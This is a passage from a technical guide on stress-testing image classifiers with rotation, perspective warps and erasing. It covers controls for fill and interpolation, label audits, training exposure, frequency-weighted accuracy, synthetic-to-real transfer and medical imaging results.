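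The corner control doesn't suit perspective distortion or erasing. A perspective warp keeps the whole picture in the frame, so pasting its fill onto an unwarped picture would hide content that the warp preserves. A better control is to shrink the picture evenly until the fill covers the same area as in the warped one. With erasing, the fill is part of the perturbation, so the tester can only compare different fills.

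#### What happened when nothing was cut off

Rotation and shifts also push content out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this explained their results by adding a black margin to every picture, wide enough that no transformation cut anything off. They trained new networks on the padded pictures and tested them with the same rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10%:

| Dataset | Pictures | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Correct at all 775 combinations |
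|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Padded | 73.60% | 46.59% | 15.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Padded | 91.81% | 70.23% | 6.55% |

Lost content can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell a lot on padded pictures, which lost none. On CIFAR-10, the drop under a random transformation was 32 points for ordinary pictures and 22 for padded ones, so cropping may account for some of it. On ImageNet, the drop was larger with padding, at 27 points compared with 13. The networks may have reacted to the moving black margin, as shifts alone also reduced accuracy far more on padded ImageNet pictures than on ordinary ones. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the padded and ordinary results come from different networks.

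Engstrom and colleagues also compared black and mirrored fill on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Random, black fill | Random, mirrored fill | All combinations, black | All combinations, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.76% | 66.42% | 8.08% | 5.37% |
| Rotations and shifts, black fill | 91.09% | 87.67% | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Rotations and shifts, mirrored fill | 88.43% | 91.05% | 41.46% | 53.95% |
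| Rotations and shifts, both fills | 90.98% | 91.28% | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Each network trained with one kind of fill did worse with the other, by about 3 points on a random transformation and by 12 to 19 points over all combinations, so part of what these networks learned was specific to the fill. Training with both nearly removed the difference on random transformations. The figures for the standard network over all combinations are less reliable, because the main results give 2.80% where this comparison gives 8.08%.

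### Resampling

To measure the damage done by blur and jagged edges alone, a tester can rotate a picture by 20° and then back. The result is upright but has gone through interpolation. *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) shows that a turn of 45° and back doesn't recover the original, because the first turn cuts off the corners. The tester can avoid this by enlarging the frame for the first turn and cropping it to the original size after the second.

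This control overstates the damage from resampling because it interpolates the image twice. When bilinear interpolation samples exactly halfway between pixels, stripes two pixels wide keep 71% of their contrast (the standard deviation of brightness) after one pass and 50% after two such passes. If accuracy falls only from 80% to 78% after the double turn, resampling probably explains little of a 14-point drop.

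If the original photos are large, the tester can separate the effect of resampling from the effect of tilt by rotating each copy only once. The tester rotates one copy at full resolution and then shrinks it to the classifier's input size. The tester shrinks a second copy first and then rotates it. Both copies have the same tilt, but the first has almost no resampling damage from the rotation, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of that damage.

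Comparing interpolation methods is easier still. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, rotated test pictures in steps of 1° around the full circle with three methods. Besides nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation, they used bicubic, which computes each pixel from 16 neighbours. CUB-200 is a collection of bird photographs, which the network received at 224 by 224 pixels. These are average accuracies over all angles:

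| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.0% | 35.1% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10, with rotations | 85.5% | 80.5% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| CUB-200, standard | 77.4% | 37.7% | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| CUB-200, with rotations | 69.9% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |

For the standard network on CUB-200, switching from nearest-neighbour to bilinear interpolation raised accuracy by 15 points, so more than a third of the 40-point drop with nearest neighbour was due to the interpolation method. On CIFAR-10 the same switch gained only 5 points, although one pixel is a much larger part of a CIFAR-10 picture. The jagged edges left by nearest neighbour may have done more harm on CUB-200 because bird species often differ in small details of their plumage. Input size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether resampling matters.

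Blur can also lower accuracy. In *RAIN* (2020), a trained convolutional network lost accuracy as the researchers removed more fine detail from its input. The interpolation used in training matters too. On CIFAR-10, the rotation-trained network was trained with nearest-neighbour rotations and did best with them, while the standard network did worst with them. *Jointly Resampling and Reconstructing Corrupted Images for Image Classification* (2022) also found that the interpolation methods used in training and testing both strongly affected accuracy.

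If the drop is about the same with all three interpolation methods and after rotation at full resolution, resampling is an unlikely cause. If it varies by 15 points, the tester should use the same interpolation method as the finished product, or rotate the original photos before shrinking them.

### Labels that no longer fit

A classifier can also lose marks for a correct answer. Whether the original label still applies depends on the classes as well as the operation:

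| Picture and label | Operation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6 | Rotation by 180° | It is now a 9 |
| Arrow pointing up | Rotation by 90° clockwise | It now points right |
| X-ray labelled by the side of the frame that shows a lesion | Rotation by 180° | The lesion is on the other side |
| Drawing of a square | Perspective distortion | It is now a different four-sided shape |
| Small object | Erasing | The object is gone |

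The rest of an image can make the correct label clear even when a transformation makes the object itself ambiguous. In a close crop of a road sign, an arrow tilted by 60° is ambiguous, but if the picture also shows the pole, people can see that the camera was tilted. In an X-ray, the anatomy may show which way up the picture should be, but erasing could cover the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, which may be the only reliable clue to which side is which.

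A skin lesion has no right way up, so rotating a photograph of one doesn't change its label. In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, a network with standard training on such photographs was 93.8% accurate on the originals and 91.7% accurate on average over rotations through the full circle.

Erasing can invalidate a label by removing the whole object. The calculation used for the dog's head shows that a centred square object filling 9% of the picture disappears completely in 7% of draws when the erased square covers 20% of the picture, in 51% when it covers 35%, and in every draw when it covers 50%. A classifier that still gives the right label with 50% erased must be using the background or guessing, so its accuracy on those pictures doesn't measure how well it recognises partly hidden objects.

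#### Auditing a sample

A label audit measures how often the original label has stopped being correct. For each operation and severity, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 200 altered pictures at random, and mix them with 200 unaltered pictures of other objects from the same test set.
2. Show each picture to three people who see neither the original label nor the classifier's answer. No one should see two versions of the same photo.
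3. Let them choose from the list of classes, with "can't tell" as an extra option. For a list of 1,000 names, offer the original label, the classifier's answer and several similar classes.
4. Mark a label as doubtful if at least two people choose something else, then have another person compare the picture with its original.

The unaltered pictures show how often people disagree with the labels without a perturbation. If the check in step 4 confirms that 10 of the 200 altered pictures have an invalid label, the estimated rate of invalid labels is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. That is precise enough to decide whether to keep a severity level, unless the estimate is close to the tester's limit, in which case a larger sample is worth the effort.

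Hu and colleagues measured people's accuracy and also checked whether people gave similar answers for the original and altered pictures. The second check is useful where the original labels are unreliable. A human limit measured on one dataset doesn't apply to another, and an audit of rotated cars doesn't justify rotating road signs by the same angle.

Auditing only the harmful flips biases the result in the classifier's favor. It removes invalid pictures that the classifier got wrong but keeps those where the object has vanished and the classifier still gives the old label, perhaps "boat" because of the water. In the invented test with 1,200 harmful flips and 200 corrections among 10,000 images, if 15% of the harmful flips had an invalid label, removing those 180 images would reduce the drop from 10 points to about 8. Auditing a random sample of all altered pictures avoids the bias. If the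 tester removes invalid pictures from the scoring, their originals must also come out of the clean score.

### Training exposure

A flat curve may show only that the classifier trained on this operation. To judge that, a tester needs the training recipe, the list of settings from which the developers trained the model. The names to look for aren't always obvious:

| Entry in the recipe | What to record |
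|---|---|
| Rotation, affine change, perspective or erasing | Range, probability, fill and interpolation |
| AutoAugment, AugMix or another bundle of transformations | Which geometric changes the bundle includes, and how strong they are |
| Cutout (blanks a square) or CutMix (pastes in a piece of another picture) | Size of the square or piece, because both resemble erasing |
| Pretrained weights | The recipe for the earlier training as well |
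| Training photographs | Whether they already show objects at many angles or partly hidden |

For the skin lesions, the network's curve was almost flat even without added rotations in training, probably because the training photographs already showed lesions at every orientation.

If a model has no published training recipe, the controls for fill and resampling can hint at whether it was trained on the transformations being tested. On CIFAR-10, under random transformations, the standard network did better with mirrored fill than with black, while the network trained with black fill did better with black. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar reversal with nearest-neighbour interpolation, also on CIFAR-10. A model that does unusually well with a library's default settings may have been trained with them. A sudden fall in accuracy beyond a round number such as 30° is another sign of such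 training, but neither sign is proof.

#### A flat average with many failures behind it

Engstrom and colleagues retrained their ImageNet network with random rotations and shifts from the same range used in the test. They also tried a harder method, in which they drew ten random transformations for each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Correct at all 775 combinations |
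|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten draws | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

The network with random training was 2.6 points more accurate on altered pictures than on unaltered ones. But it had lost 10 points of clean accuracy, and it failed at some combination of angle and shift on almost as many pictures as the standard network. A tester who looked only at the drop would miss both problems and might call the network perfectly robust. Training on the worst of ten draws raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy.

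On CIFAR-10, training with random transformations helped much more in the worst case, raising accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90%. That was still 32 points below the 90.92% accuracy under one random transformation, so an almost flat average can hide many images that the model gets wrong under some transformation. A flat curve therefore needs a worst-case test when the model is known to have trained on such transformations.

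#### Exposure to something similar

Removing the test operation from training doesn't guarantee a fair test, because training on a similar operation can have much the same effect. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built 512 training schemes from nine basic transformations and tested them on the 15 defects in CIFAR-10-C. To measure similarity, they describe each transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in a network's internal summary $\hat f$ of a picture:

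$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right].$$

The distance between a training scheme and a defect is then the distance to the closest transformation $a$ in a large sample $A$ from the scheme:

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\left\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\right\|,$$

where $c$ runs over random versions of the defect. For 12 of the 15 defects, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so networks tended to make fewer errors on defects that resembled something in their training.

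The formula uses the closest transformation instead of the average one because a little exposure to a transformation in training can be enough to keep error on it low. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise (scattered pixels of extreme brightness) and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was nearly zero. A recipe that rotates only a small fraction of the pictures may therefore count as substantial exposure to rotation.

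They then assembled ten new defects that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network with ordinary training. All seven special training methods did worse on the new set. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, reduced the error from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new set. AugMix kept more of its advantage, with an error of 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on the new set. Methods that used broader mixtures of transformations generally kept more of their advantage.

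The ten new defects include neither rotation nor perspective distortion, but one of them, a checkerboard pattern that covers parts of the picture, resembles erasing. AutoAugment reduced the error on this pattern more than any other method, from 49.4% to 43.8%. Mintun and colleagues suggest that AutoAugment's geometric changes leave empty areas that resemble the covered squares. If so, training on rotated pictures with black corners could also improve results in an erasing test with black rectangles, and a tester should record such training as possible exposure to erasing.

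### Repairing a model without spoiling the test

The controls help decide what to fix. If black corners cause most of the drop and the product never creates any, the test needs a different fill. If the product does create them when it straightens or pads photos, the same result points to a real fault. A drop that remains with other fills, at full resolution and on pictures with valid labels is good evidence that the model handles the operation badly.

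Training on the worst of several draws is a reasonable first fix for rotation. Engstrom and colleagues found that using ten draws made training take about six times as long. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) adds a training penalty to make the network's outputs more stable under such transformations. Gandikota and colleagues tried two such penalties on CIFAR-10 with rotations through the full 360 degrees, and worst-case accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.1% with one and 52.3% with the other.

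The range of angles should match what the product needs, and few products need to recognise objects such as cars upside down. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 91.34% clean accuracy with worst-of-ten training for rotations of up to 30°. Gandikota and colleagues' network had only 69.3% with similar training for the full circle. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but full-circle training is also much harder for a network.

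Some fixes don't change the trained model. Engstrom and colleagues classified each input by a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly altered copies, rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%. On ImageNet, voting raised the standard network's worst-case accuracy over all 775 combinations of rotation and shift from 31.42% to 40.21%, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.96% to 73.19%. Combining voting with worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy to 56.45%. On CIFAR-10, voting wasn't worthwhile with the standard network, because it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and raised worst-case accuracy by only 5.

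Gandikota and colleagues instead rotated every picture to a standard orientation before classification, using the average direction in which its brightness changes. With this step in both training and testing, average accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 40.1% to 84.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.0%. Adding the step only at test time to a network trained on rotated pictures lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 79.3%, possibly because the network had not been trained on pictures interpolated twice.

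After any repair, the old test is less informative because the model has now trained on something close to it. Mintun and colleagues compare this with ordinary machine learning, where developers keep some images out of training to test the result. They argue for doing the same with transformations, and for making the held-out ones unlike those used for development. For an app that recognises packaged goods, where nearly all photos tilt by less than 20°, the split could look like this:

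| Purpose | Rotation | Missing regions | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 20°, several fills and interpolation methods | Noise rectangles, up to 20% of the area | None |
| Choosing between repaired models | 10°, 20° and 30° | Grey squares, 10% and 20% | None |
| Final test | 25° and 35°, cropped to remove the fill | Pasted fingers and price tags | Two fixed slants |

Each row needs its own photos, and nobody should look at the final results while the team is still choosing between models. The test at 10° and 20° on new photos shows whether the repair works under the conditions it was meant for. The final row shows whether the model learned more than the specific settings used in training. Leaving perspective distortion out of training is a disadvantage if users often photograph packages at a slant. In that case, the team should train on it and hold back another distortion,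 such as images curved as if wrapped around a bottle.

If a poor final test result leads to more training, the settings used in that test have become part of development, and the next release needs new ones. Changing a rotation from 35° to 37° is not enough, because the two have nearly the same effect on a network.

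## What the results say about a classifier in use

A drop in accuracy that remains after the control runs matters more to users the more closely the altered pictures resemble their photos and the more often they take photos like that.

### What the operations imitate

Of the three changes, rotation is the closest to what happens in real use. Rolling a camera about its line of sight turns the picture and changes little else, except that the corners show more of the scene, whereas a rotated test image has fill there.

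Perspective distortion is more limited. A homography is exact in two cases: when the scene is flat, and when the camera turns about its own centre without moving. Write a pixel as $\mathbf{x} = (x, y, 1)$. Let the matrix $K$ describe the camera's focal length and image centre, $R$ its rotation and $\mathbf{t}$ its movement. A point at depth $Z$ then appears in the second photo at

$$\mathbf{x}' \sim K R K^{-1}\mathbf{x} + \frac{1}{Z}K\mathbf{t},$$

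where $\sim$ means that the two sides agree once each is divided by its third coordinate. If the camera only turns, $\mathbf{t}$ is zero and the same matrix moves every pixel, whatever its depth. If the camera moves, the new position depends on $Z$. In a flat scene, $1/Z$ is a linear function of the pixel's position, so one homography still fits. In a scene with real depth, it generally doesn't.

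If a phone camera with a focal length of 224 pixels moves 10 cm sideways, a package 50 cm away shifts by 45 pixels in the picture and a wall 1 m away shifts by 22. A homography that puts the package in the right place would misplace the wall by 22 pixels, about a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide picture.

A perspective warp can't show a side of an object that the original photo doesn't contain. If a box 20 cm wide and 8 cm deep is photographed from far away, at 30° to one side, its front looks $20\cos 30° = 17.3$ cm wide and its side panel adds $8\sin 30° = 4$ cm. The outline is 21.3 cm wide, and 19% of it is a panel that a photo from straight ahead doesn't show. Warping the straight-ahead photo to narrow the front correctly gives an outline of 17.3 cm and no side panel. The real photo could be easier to recognise than the warped one if the panel carries the brand name, or harder if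 it carries only a list of ingredients.

Lee and colleagues' tests with pasted objects suggest that erasing only roughly imitates a real hand or branch blocking the view. Real conditions also occur together, and the three operations don't cover all of them. A shopper who holds the phone crooked in one hand may also shake it, and a shiny package photographed at an angle may show glare.

### Weighting a sweep by frequency

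A plain average over the levels of a sweep counts rare and common angles equally. To estimate accuracy in use, the tester can multiply the accuracy in each range of angles by the share of photos in that range, and add the results:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{use}} = \sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{acc}_b,$$

where $w_b$ is the share of photos in range $b$ and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the accuracy there. For an invented app that logs the tilt of each upload, the sum could look like this:

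| Tilt | Share of photos | Accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5° | 70% | 80% | 56.0 |
| 5° to 15° | 25% | 76% | 19.0 |
| 15° to 30° | 5% | 62% | 3.1 |
| All photos | 100% | | 78.1 |

The estimated accuracy is 78.1%. The unweighted mean of the three accuracies is lower, at 72.7%, because it gives the steepest 5% of photos a third of the weight.

Of the 21.9 points of error, 14.0 come from nearly upright photos, 6.0 from the middle range and 1.9 from the steepest. Making the classifier as accurate at every angle as it is below 5° would raise overall accuracy only to 80%. The developers may still want to do this if a few people take most of the steep photos, perhaps because they can use only one hand, since those people would get a wrong answer for 38% of their steep photos.

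A log of 1,000 photos is large enough. At that size, the 5% share has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Moving 1.4% of the photos from the first range to the last changes the estimate by only a quarter of a point, which is less than the error from the assumptions behind the calculation.

#### What the estimate assumes

The main assumption is that tilt is unrelated to anything else that makes a photo hard to classify. A sweep rotates the same pictures to every angle, so the steeply tilted ones are as sharp and well lit as the upright ones. In real uploads, steeply tilted photos may also be blurrier because people took them in a hurry. If blur lowers accuracy in the steepest range from 62% to 42%, the estimate for that range is 20 points too high, although the overall estimate is only one point too high.

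The tester can check this with labelled uploads. Of 1,000, about 50 would be tilted by 15° to 30°. If the sweep's 62% accuracy holds for real photos, accuracy on those 50 should usually be within 13 points of 62%, so a result of 42% would be a reason to distrust the sweep.

The calculation also assumes that the test pictures start upright. If they are uploads, many are already tilted, and turning them by another 10° leaves them at a mixture of angles. The tester can first straighten them using the logged tilt. The accuracy for a range should reflect the angles within it. Most photos in the steepest range probably tilt by closer to 15° than 30°, so testing only at 30° would underestimate the app's accuracy.

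To judge how much a combination of two conditions matters in use, we need to know how often they occur in the same photo. When 5% of photos are steeply tilted and 5% have a large hidden area, 0.25% would have both problems if the two were independent. The share in the log might be 2% if people who hold the phone awkwardly also tend to cover the lens.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define a similar quantity for a single picture. It is the probability of a correct answer when a random change $\delta$, up to a fixed size, comes from a stated distribution $P$:

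$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\right].$$

Averaging $R$ over the test pictures gives a frequency-weighted accuracy. Because $P$ can differ from picture to picture, this definition doesn't assume that the change is unrelated to whatever else makes a picture hard to classify, but someone would have to measure how the two are related.

Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to tissue slides. A ResNet-18 network was right on 90.68% of unaltered slides, but its probability of a correct answer was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 did better on unaltered slides but lost that advantage under the saturation changes, where it scored 76.89%. The 0.14-point difference is too small to show that it was less robust. These probabilities apply to corruption settings that the researchers adapted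 from general computer vision, and they don't measure how often a hospital's slides are blurred.

### The dispute over transfer

Weighting corrects for how often a condition occurs, but it doesn't show whether a classifier that does well on altered pictures also does well on real ones. Researchers have disagreed about this.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included noise, blur, simulated weather, compression, artistic styles and adversarial examples. The natural conditions used unmodified images, such as the new ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues, pictures of objects in varied scenes, and video frames.

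A model with higher clean accuracy usually does better on other pictures too, so the researchers separated the two effects. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 models with standard training, which predicts accuracy on the new pictures, $\mathrm{acc}_2$, from accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_1$. A model's effective robustness is what it achieves beyond the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

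Suppose the curve predicts 70% accuracy on the new pictures for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and 80% for a model with 90% clean accuracy. If the first model scores 75% on the new pictures, its effective robustness is 5 points. If the second scores 76%, its effective robustness is −4 points, even though it is slightly more accurate on those pictures than the first.

By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly at best, but clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the new ImageNet test set almost perfectly. The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more diverse collections, and even their gains were small. Three of these exceptions had an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points, while another model trained on 300 million images had −0.23.

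Small changes between neighbouring video frames were another exception. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another, meaning that they lost less accuracy than expected from their starting accuracy. But they started lower, and ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network without it. The smaller loss is therefore of little use to somebody who needs correct labels.

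Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They collected 1,000 blurry photos from the web and found that every method that helped on the synthetic damage in ImageNet-C also helped on the real blur. They also tested classifiers on 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining two kinds of heavy data augmentation lowered a ResNet-50's error on these renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photos of the same classes hardly changed.

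The benefit did not extend to every real change. A network trained on shop fronts in North America had roughly double the error on French ones, where the buildings themselves looked different. The error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best augmentation method only reduced it to 55.4%.

#### A test with hidden clothes and new viewpoints

One dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues is especially relevant to erasing and perspective. DeepFashion Remixed sorts photos of clothing by how much of the garment is hidden, the viewpoint, the size and the zoom. The training photos show partly hidden clothes from the side or back. The score is mean average precision (mAP). For each type of clothing, the system ranks the photos by its confidence, and average precision is high if the photos that contain it come first. If the only two correct photos rank first and third, it is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. The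 mAP is the mean over all types, given here out of 100:

| Training | Photos like the training set | Little or nothing hidden | Much hidden | Clothes not worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6 | 51.5 | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| With random erasing | 78.9 | 52.5 | 42.6 | 53.4 |
| With style transfer | 80.2 | 54.6 | 43.2 | 58.4 |

Training with random erasing raised the score on heavily hidden clothes by 1.4 points, barely more than the 1.3 points on ordinary photos. Style transfer, which repaints training pictures in the style of artworks and hides nothing, helped more. Erasing also raised the score on clothes that nobody is wearing by 2.9 points, more than on hidden ones. If training on erased rectangles taught the network to cope with real obstruction in particular, the gain should have been largest on hidden clothes.

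The dataset doesn't isolate the effect of hiding part of a garment, however. Scores also fell by 26 points when *less* of the garment was hidden than in training, so hiding more of it can't be the only reason for the low scores. The groups of photos probably differ in other ways, such as which clothes they contain.

#### How far the findings agree

The two groups partly measured different things. Taori and colleagues looked for gains beyond those expected from clean accuracy, across several natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues included real changes that resemble the synthetic ones, and found the clearest benefits there. The synthetic blur in ImageNet-C resembles real blur, but none of its corruptions resemble a shift to French architecture. Mintun and colleagues later found that training helps most with defects similar to those seen in training, which fits this explanation.

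Later work has narrowed the question but not settled it. In a literature review, Wei and colleagues report that robustness to synthetic changes carries over to some natural changes more than others, and that a model's pretraining affects the relationship between the two. They also tried to predict whole models' accuracy on recaptured pictures from paired synthetic results, with mixed success that depended on the target and on the simpler method used for comparison.

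A classifier's results across a range of rotations should predict its performance on crooked photos better than its results on planar warps predict its performance on photos from new viewpoints. This is an inference from how closely each operation resembles the real change, and neither the blur photos nor the clothing images test it.

### Recaptured pictures

Physical recapture gives a more direct test, because the same picture appears in both the synthetic and the real condition. Wei and colleagues ran recapture experiments with 1,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes. The photographs came from existing datasets, which show these pictures on a screen under 54 conditions and as prints under 162 conditions, with changes in the surroundings and the camera sensor. The researchers used half of the pictures for development and half for evaluation.

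They asked whether synthetic tests can show which pictures are worth photographing. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it labelled correctly when unaltered and made 18 damaged copies of each, with nine kinds of damage at two severities. They then averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class:

$$U_i = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{c=1}^{18} p_{i,c}.$$

Here $p_{i,c}$ is that probability for copy $c$ of picture $i$, and a low average means high risk. They compared this ranking with one based on 18 milder copies, made by flips, shifts, zooms, rotations of 5° and 10° in both directions, and changes in gamma (a brightness curve). Another ranking used only the confidence on the unaltered picture. The table shows how many of all failures were among the riskiest 20% of pictures, in conditions where the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy:

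| Ranking | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged copies | 67% | 45% |
| Geometric and gamma copies | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the unaltered picture | 58% | 36% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |
| Highest possible | 88% | 64% |

The highest possible share is below 100% because often more than 20% of the pictures fail.

In a set of 500 pictures of which 83 fail, photographing 100 at random would find about 17 failures. Choosing the 100 by the classifier's confidence on the unaltered pictures would find about 48. Choosing them by the geometric and gamma copies would find about 50, and by the damaged copies about 56. Synthetic damage can therefore save a good deal of photography, but the geometric copies add little to what confidence already shows.

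Rotation tests may still be useful for planning physical tests. The recaptures varied the surroundings and the sensor, and changes in noise, blur and brightness probably imitate those variations better than a 10° rotation does. The geometric changes were also mild, and none used erasing or perspective distortion. Wei and colleagues used real failures to pick the best 18 of 30 mild changes, which raised the share of failures found by less than half a percentage point, but those 30 didn't include rotation beyond 10° either. Warped and erased copies might well rank the pictures better for recaptures taken at a slant or with part of the view blocked, but these results don't show whether they would.

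Using six randomly chosen kinds of damaged copy instead of all 18 takes less computation, and the method still kept on average 81% of its advantage over the classifier's confidence on the unaltered picture on screens and 92% on prints. Most of the scores' predictive value disappeared when the researchers gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, so the scores need to come from the individual pictures.

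#### Where the ranking stops working

In 86 of the 162 print conditions, the classifiers averaged below 20% accuracy. In these extreme conditions, the ranking separated failures from successes with an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the deepfake test) of 0.512, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. About 96% of the pictures failed, so there were hardly any successes to separate from the failures. In the mild conditions, the AUROC was 0.80 for prints and 0.85 for screens. Human review of the labels on recaptured pictures is still pending, so some of the pictures may be impossible for people to recognise too.

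The results also held when the researchers swapped the development and evaluation halves. This check is useful, but both halves share the same classifiers and camera set-ups, so another product with its own camera could give different figures.

A tester who photographs only the riskiest pictures should not report the error rate on those pictures as the product's error rate. In the example with 500 pictures, 56 of the 100 chosen ones fail, compared with 83 of all 500. Estimating accuracy requires a random sample, so some of the pictures photographed should be chosen at random.

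### Medical images

Accuracy or a ranking score alone may miss the harm that image changes cause, as tests of medical classifiers show. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) tested changes in brightness, contrast, gamma, sharpness and blur at six severities on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, but no geometric changes. In most cases the AUROC, a ranking score, stayed about the same, while the true-positive rate (the share of sick patients the system flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags) shifted at a fixed threshold.

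Changing the images can leave the AUROC the same but alter which patients are flagged. Suppose a system flags every score of 0.5 or more, and brightening the images lowers all scores by 0.1. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but a sick patient whose score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 is no longer flagged. A sweep for such a product should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at the product's threshold.

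The changes also affected some diseases and groups of patients more than others, so Islam and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each. Vision transformers had steadier rates than convolutional networks, but lost much of that advantage without pretraining on ImageNet. The researchers also say that tests should match the clinical use. Rotation, for example, matters more for hand-held photographs of skin than for a machine that holds patients in a fixed position.

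#### The 2026 chest X-ray challenge

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, report a more recent test that does include geometric changes, though none of the three operations. In its first task, six teams' systems had to recognise 30 findings in 1,400 X-rays that radiologists had reviewed. For the robustness test, the organisers enlarged or shrank each X-ray by 10%, shifted it by 10% along both axes, and added noise to about half of them. The results for the best system were:

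| Score | Original X-rays | Altered X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.5854 | 0.5292 |
| AUROC | 0.926 | 0.903 |
| Recall (share of findings detected at the threshold) | 0.296 | 0.194 |

Mean average precision was 0.056 lower on the altered X-rays. The 95% intervals overlap (0.540 to 0.621 for the originals and 0.469 to 0.579 for the altered X-rays), but they don't account for the pairing of each original with its altered version. All six systems scored lower on the altered X-rays, by 0.027 to 0.093, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the systems were tested on the same images, so their results aren't independent.

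Recall fell by a third, while AUROC, a ranking score, fell by only 0.023. Here too, the ranking score would understate the effect on patients at a hospital that used the fixed threshold.

The test can't show which change caused the loss. Each X-ray received one random combination of changes at one strength, so the results also don't show how performance varies with strength. If the scaling is about the centre, between 11% and 25% of the X-ray's area falls outside the frame. A finding near the edge of the chest could then be cut off while its label stays, and some of the loss would be due to this flaw in the test. The teams' systems also differed in which changes they had seen in training. At least one team had trained on scaled and shifted X-rays, and its system still lost 0.040.

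In the second task, the synthetic changes did not predict the effect of a real change of setting. The systems had to recognise six findings for which they had no labelled training examples. The synthetic changes lowered the scores of all three systems, the best from 0.432 to 0.360. But all three scored higher on X-rays from another institution than on those from the source of the training data (0.514 against 0.436 for the best).

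The new institution was not necessarily easier in general. Dong and colleagues point out that its test set had only 79 images and that the selection process may have favoured clear examples. The findings were also distributed differently, with scoliosis in 35% of those images and 80% of the others, and average precision depends on how common a finding is. A perturbation test covers only changes to the pixels, not the changes in patients and labels that also come with a real change of setting.

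*Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested four pretrained chest X-ray networks with noise, brightness and contrast changes, and two adversarial attacks. The largest fall in AUROC was 0.12, under an attack. Retraining a small part on top of the networks with altered copies of the images recovered up to 0.10. The gain may come from training on the same kinds of change used in the test.

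### Claims that a sweep supports

A claim from a sweep should name the pictures, the operation and its strength. Each row below pairs such a claim, based on invented results, with a broader one that people might wrongly draw from it:

| The sweep supports | The sweep does not support | Evidence needed for the broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| On these 10,000 photos, rotation by 20° with black fill lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. | The app is right 70% of the time when users tilt the phone by 20°. | Labelled user photos with that tilt |
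| With the logged tilts, and if tilt is unrelated to other difficulties, the estimated accuracy is 78.1%. | Users will get the right answer 78.1% of the time. | A random sample of labelled uploads |
| Model A was more accurate than model B at 10°, 20° and 30°, and neither trained on rotation. | Model A is more robust than model B. | Tests of both models under the other conditions that the product meets |
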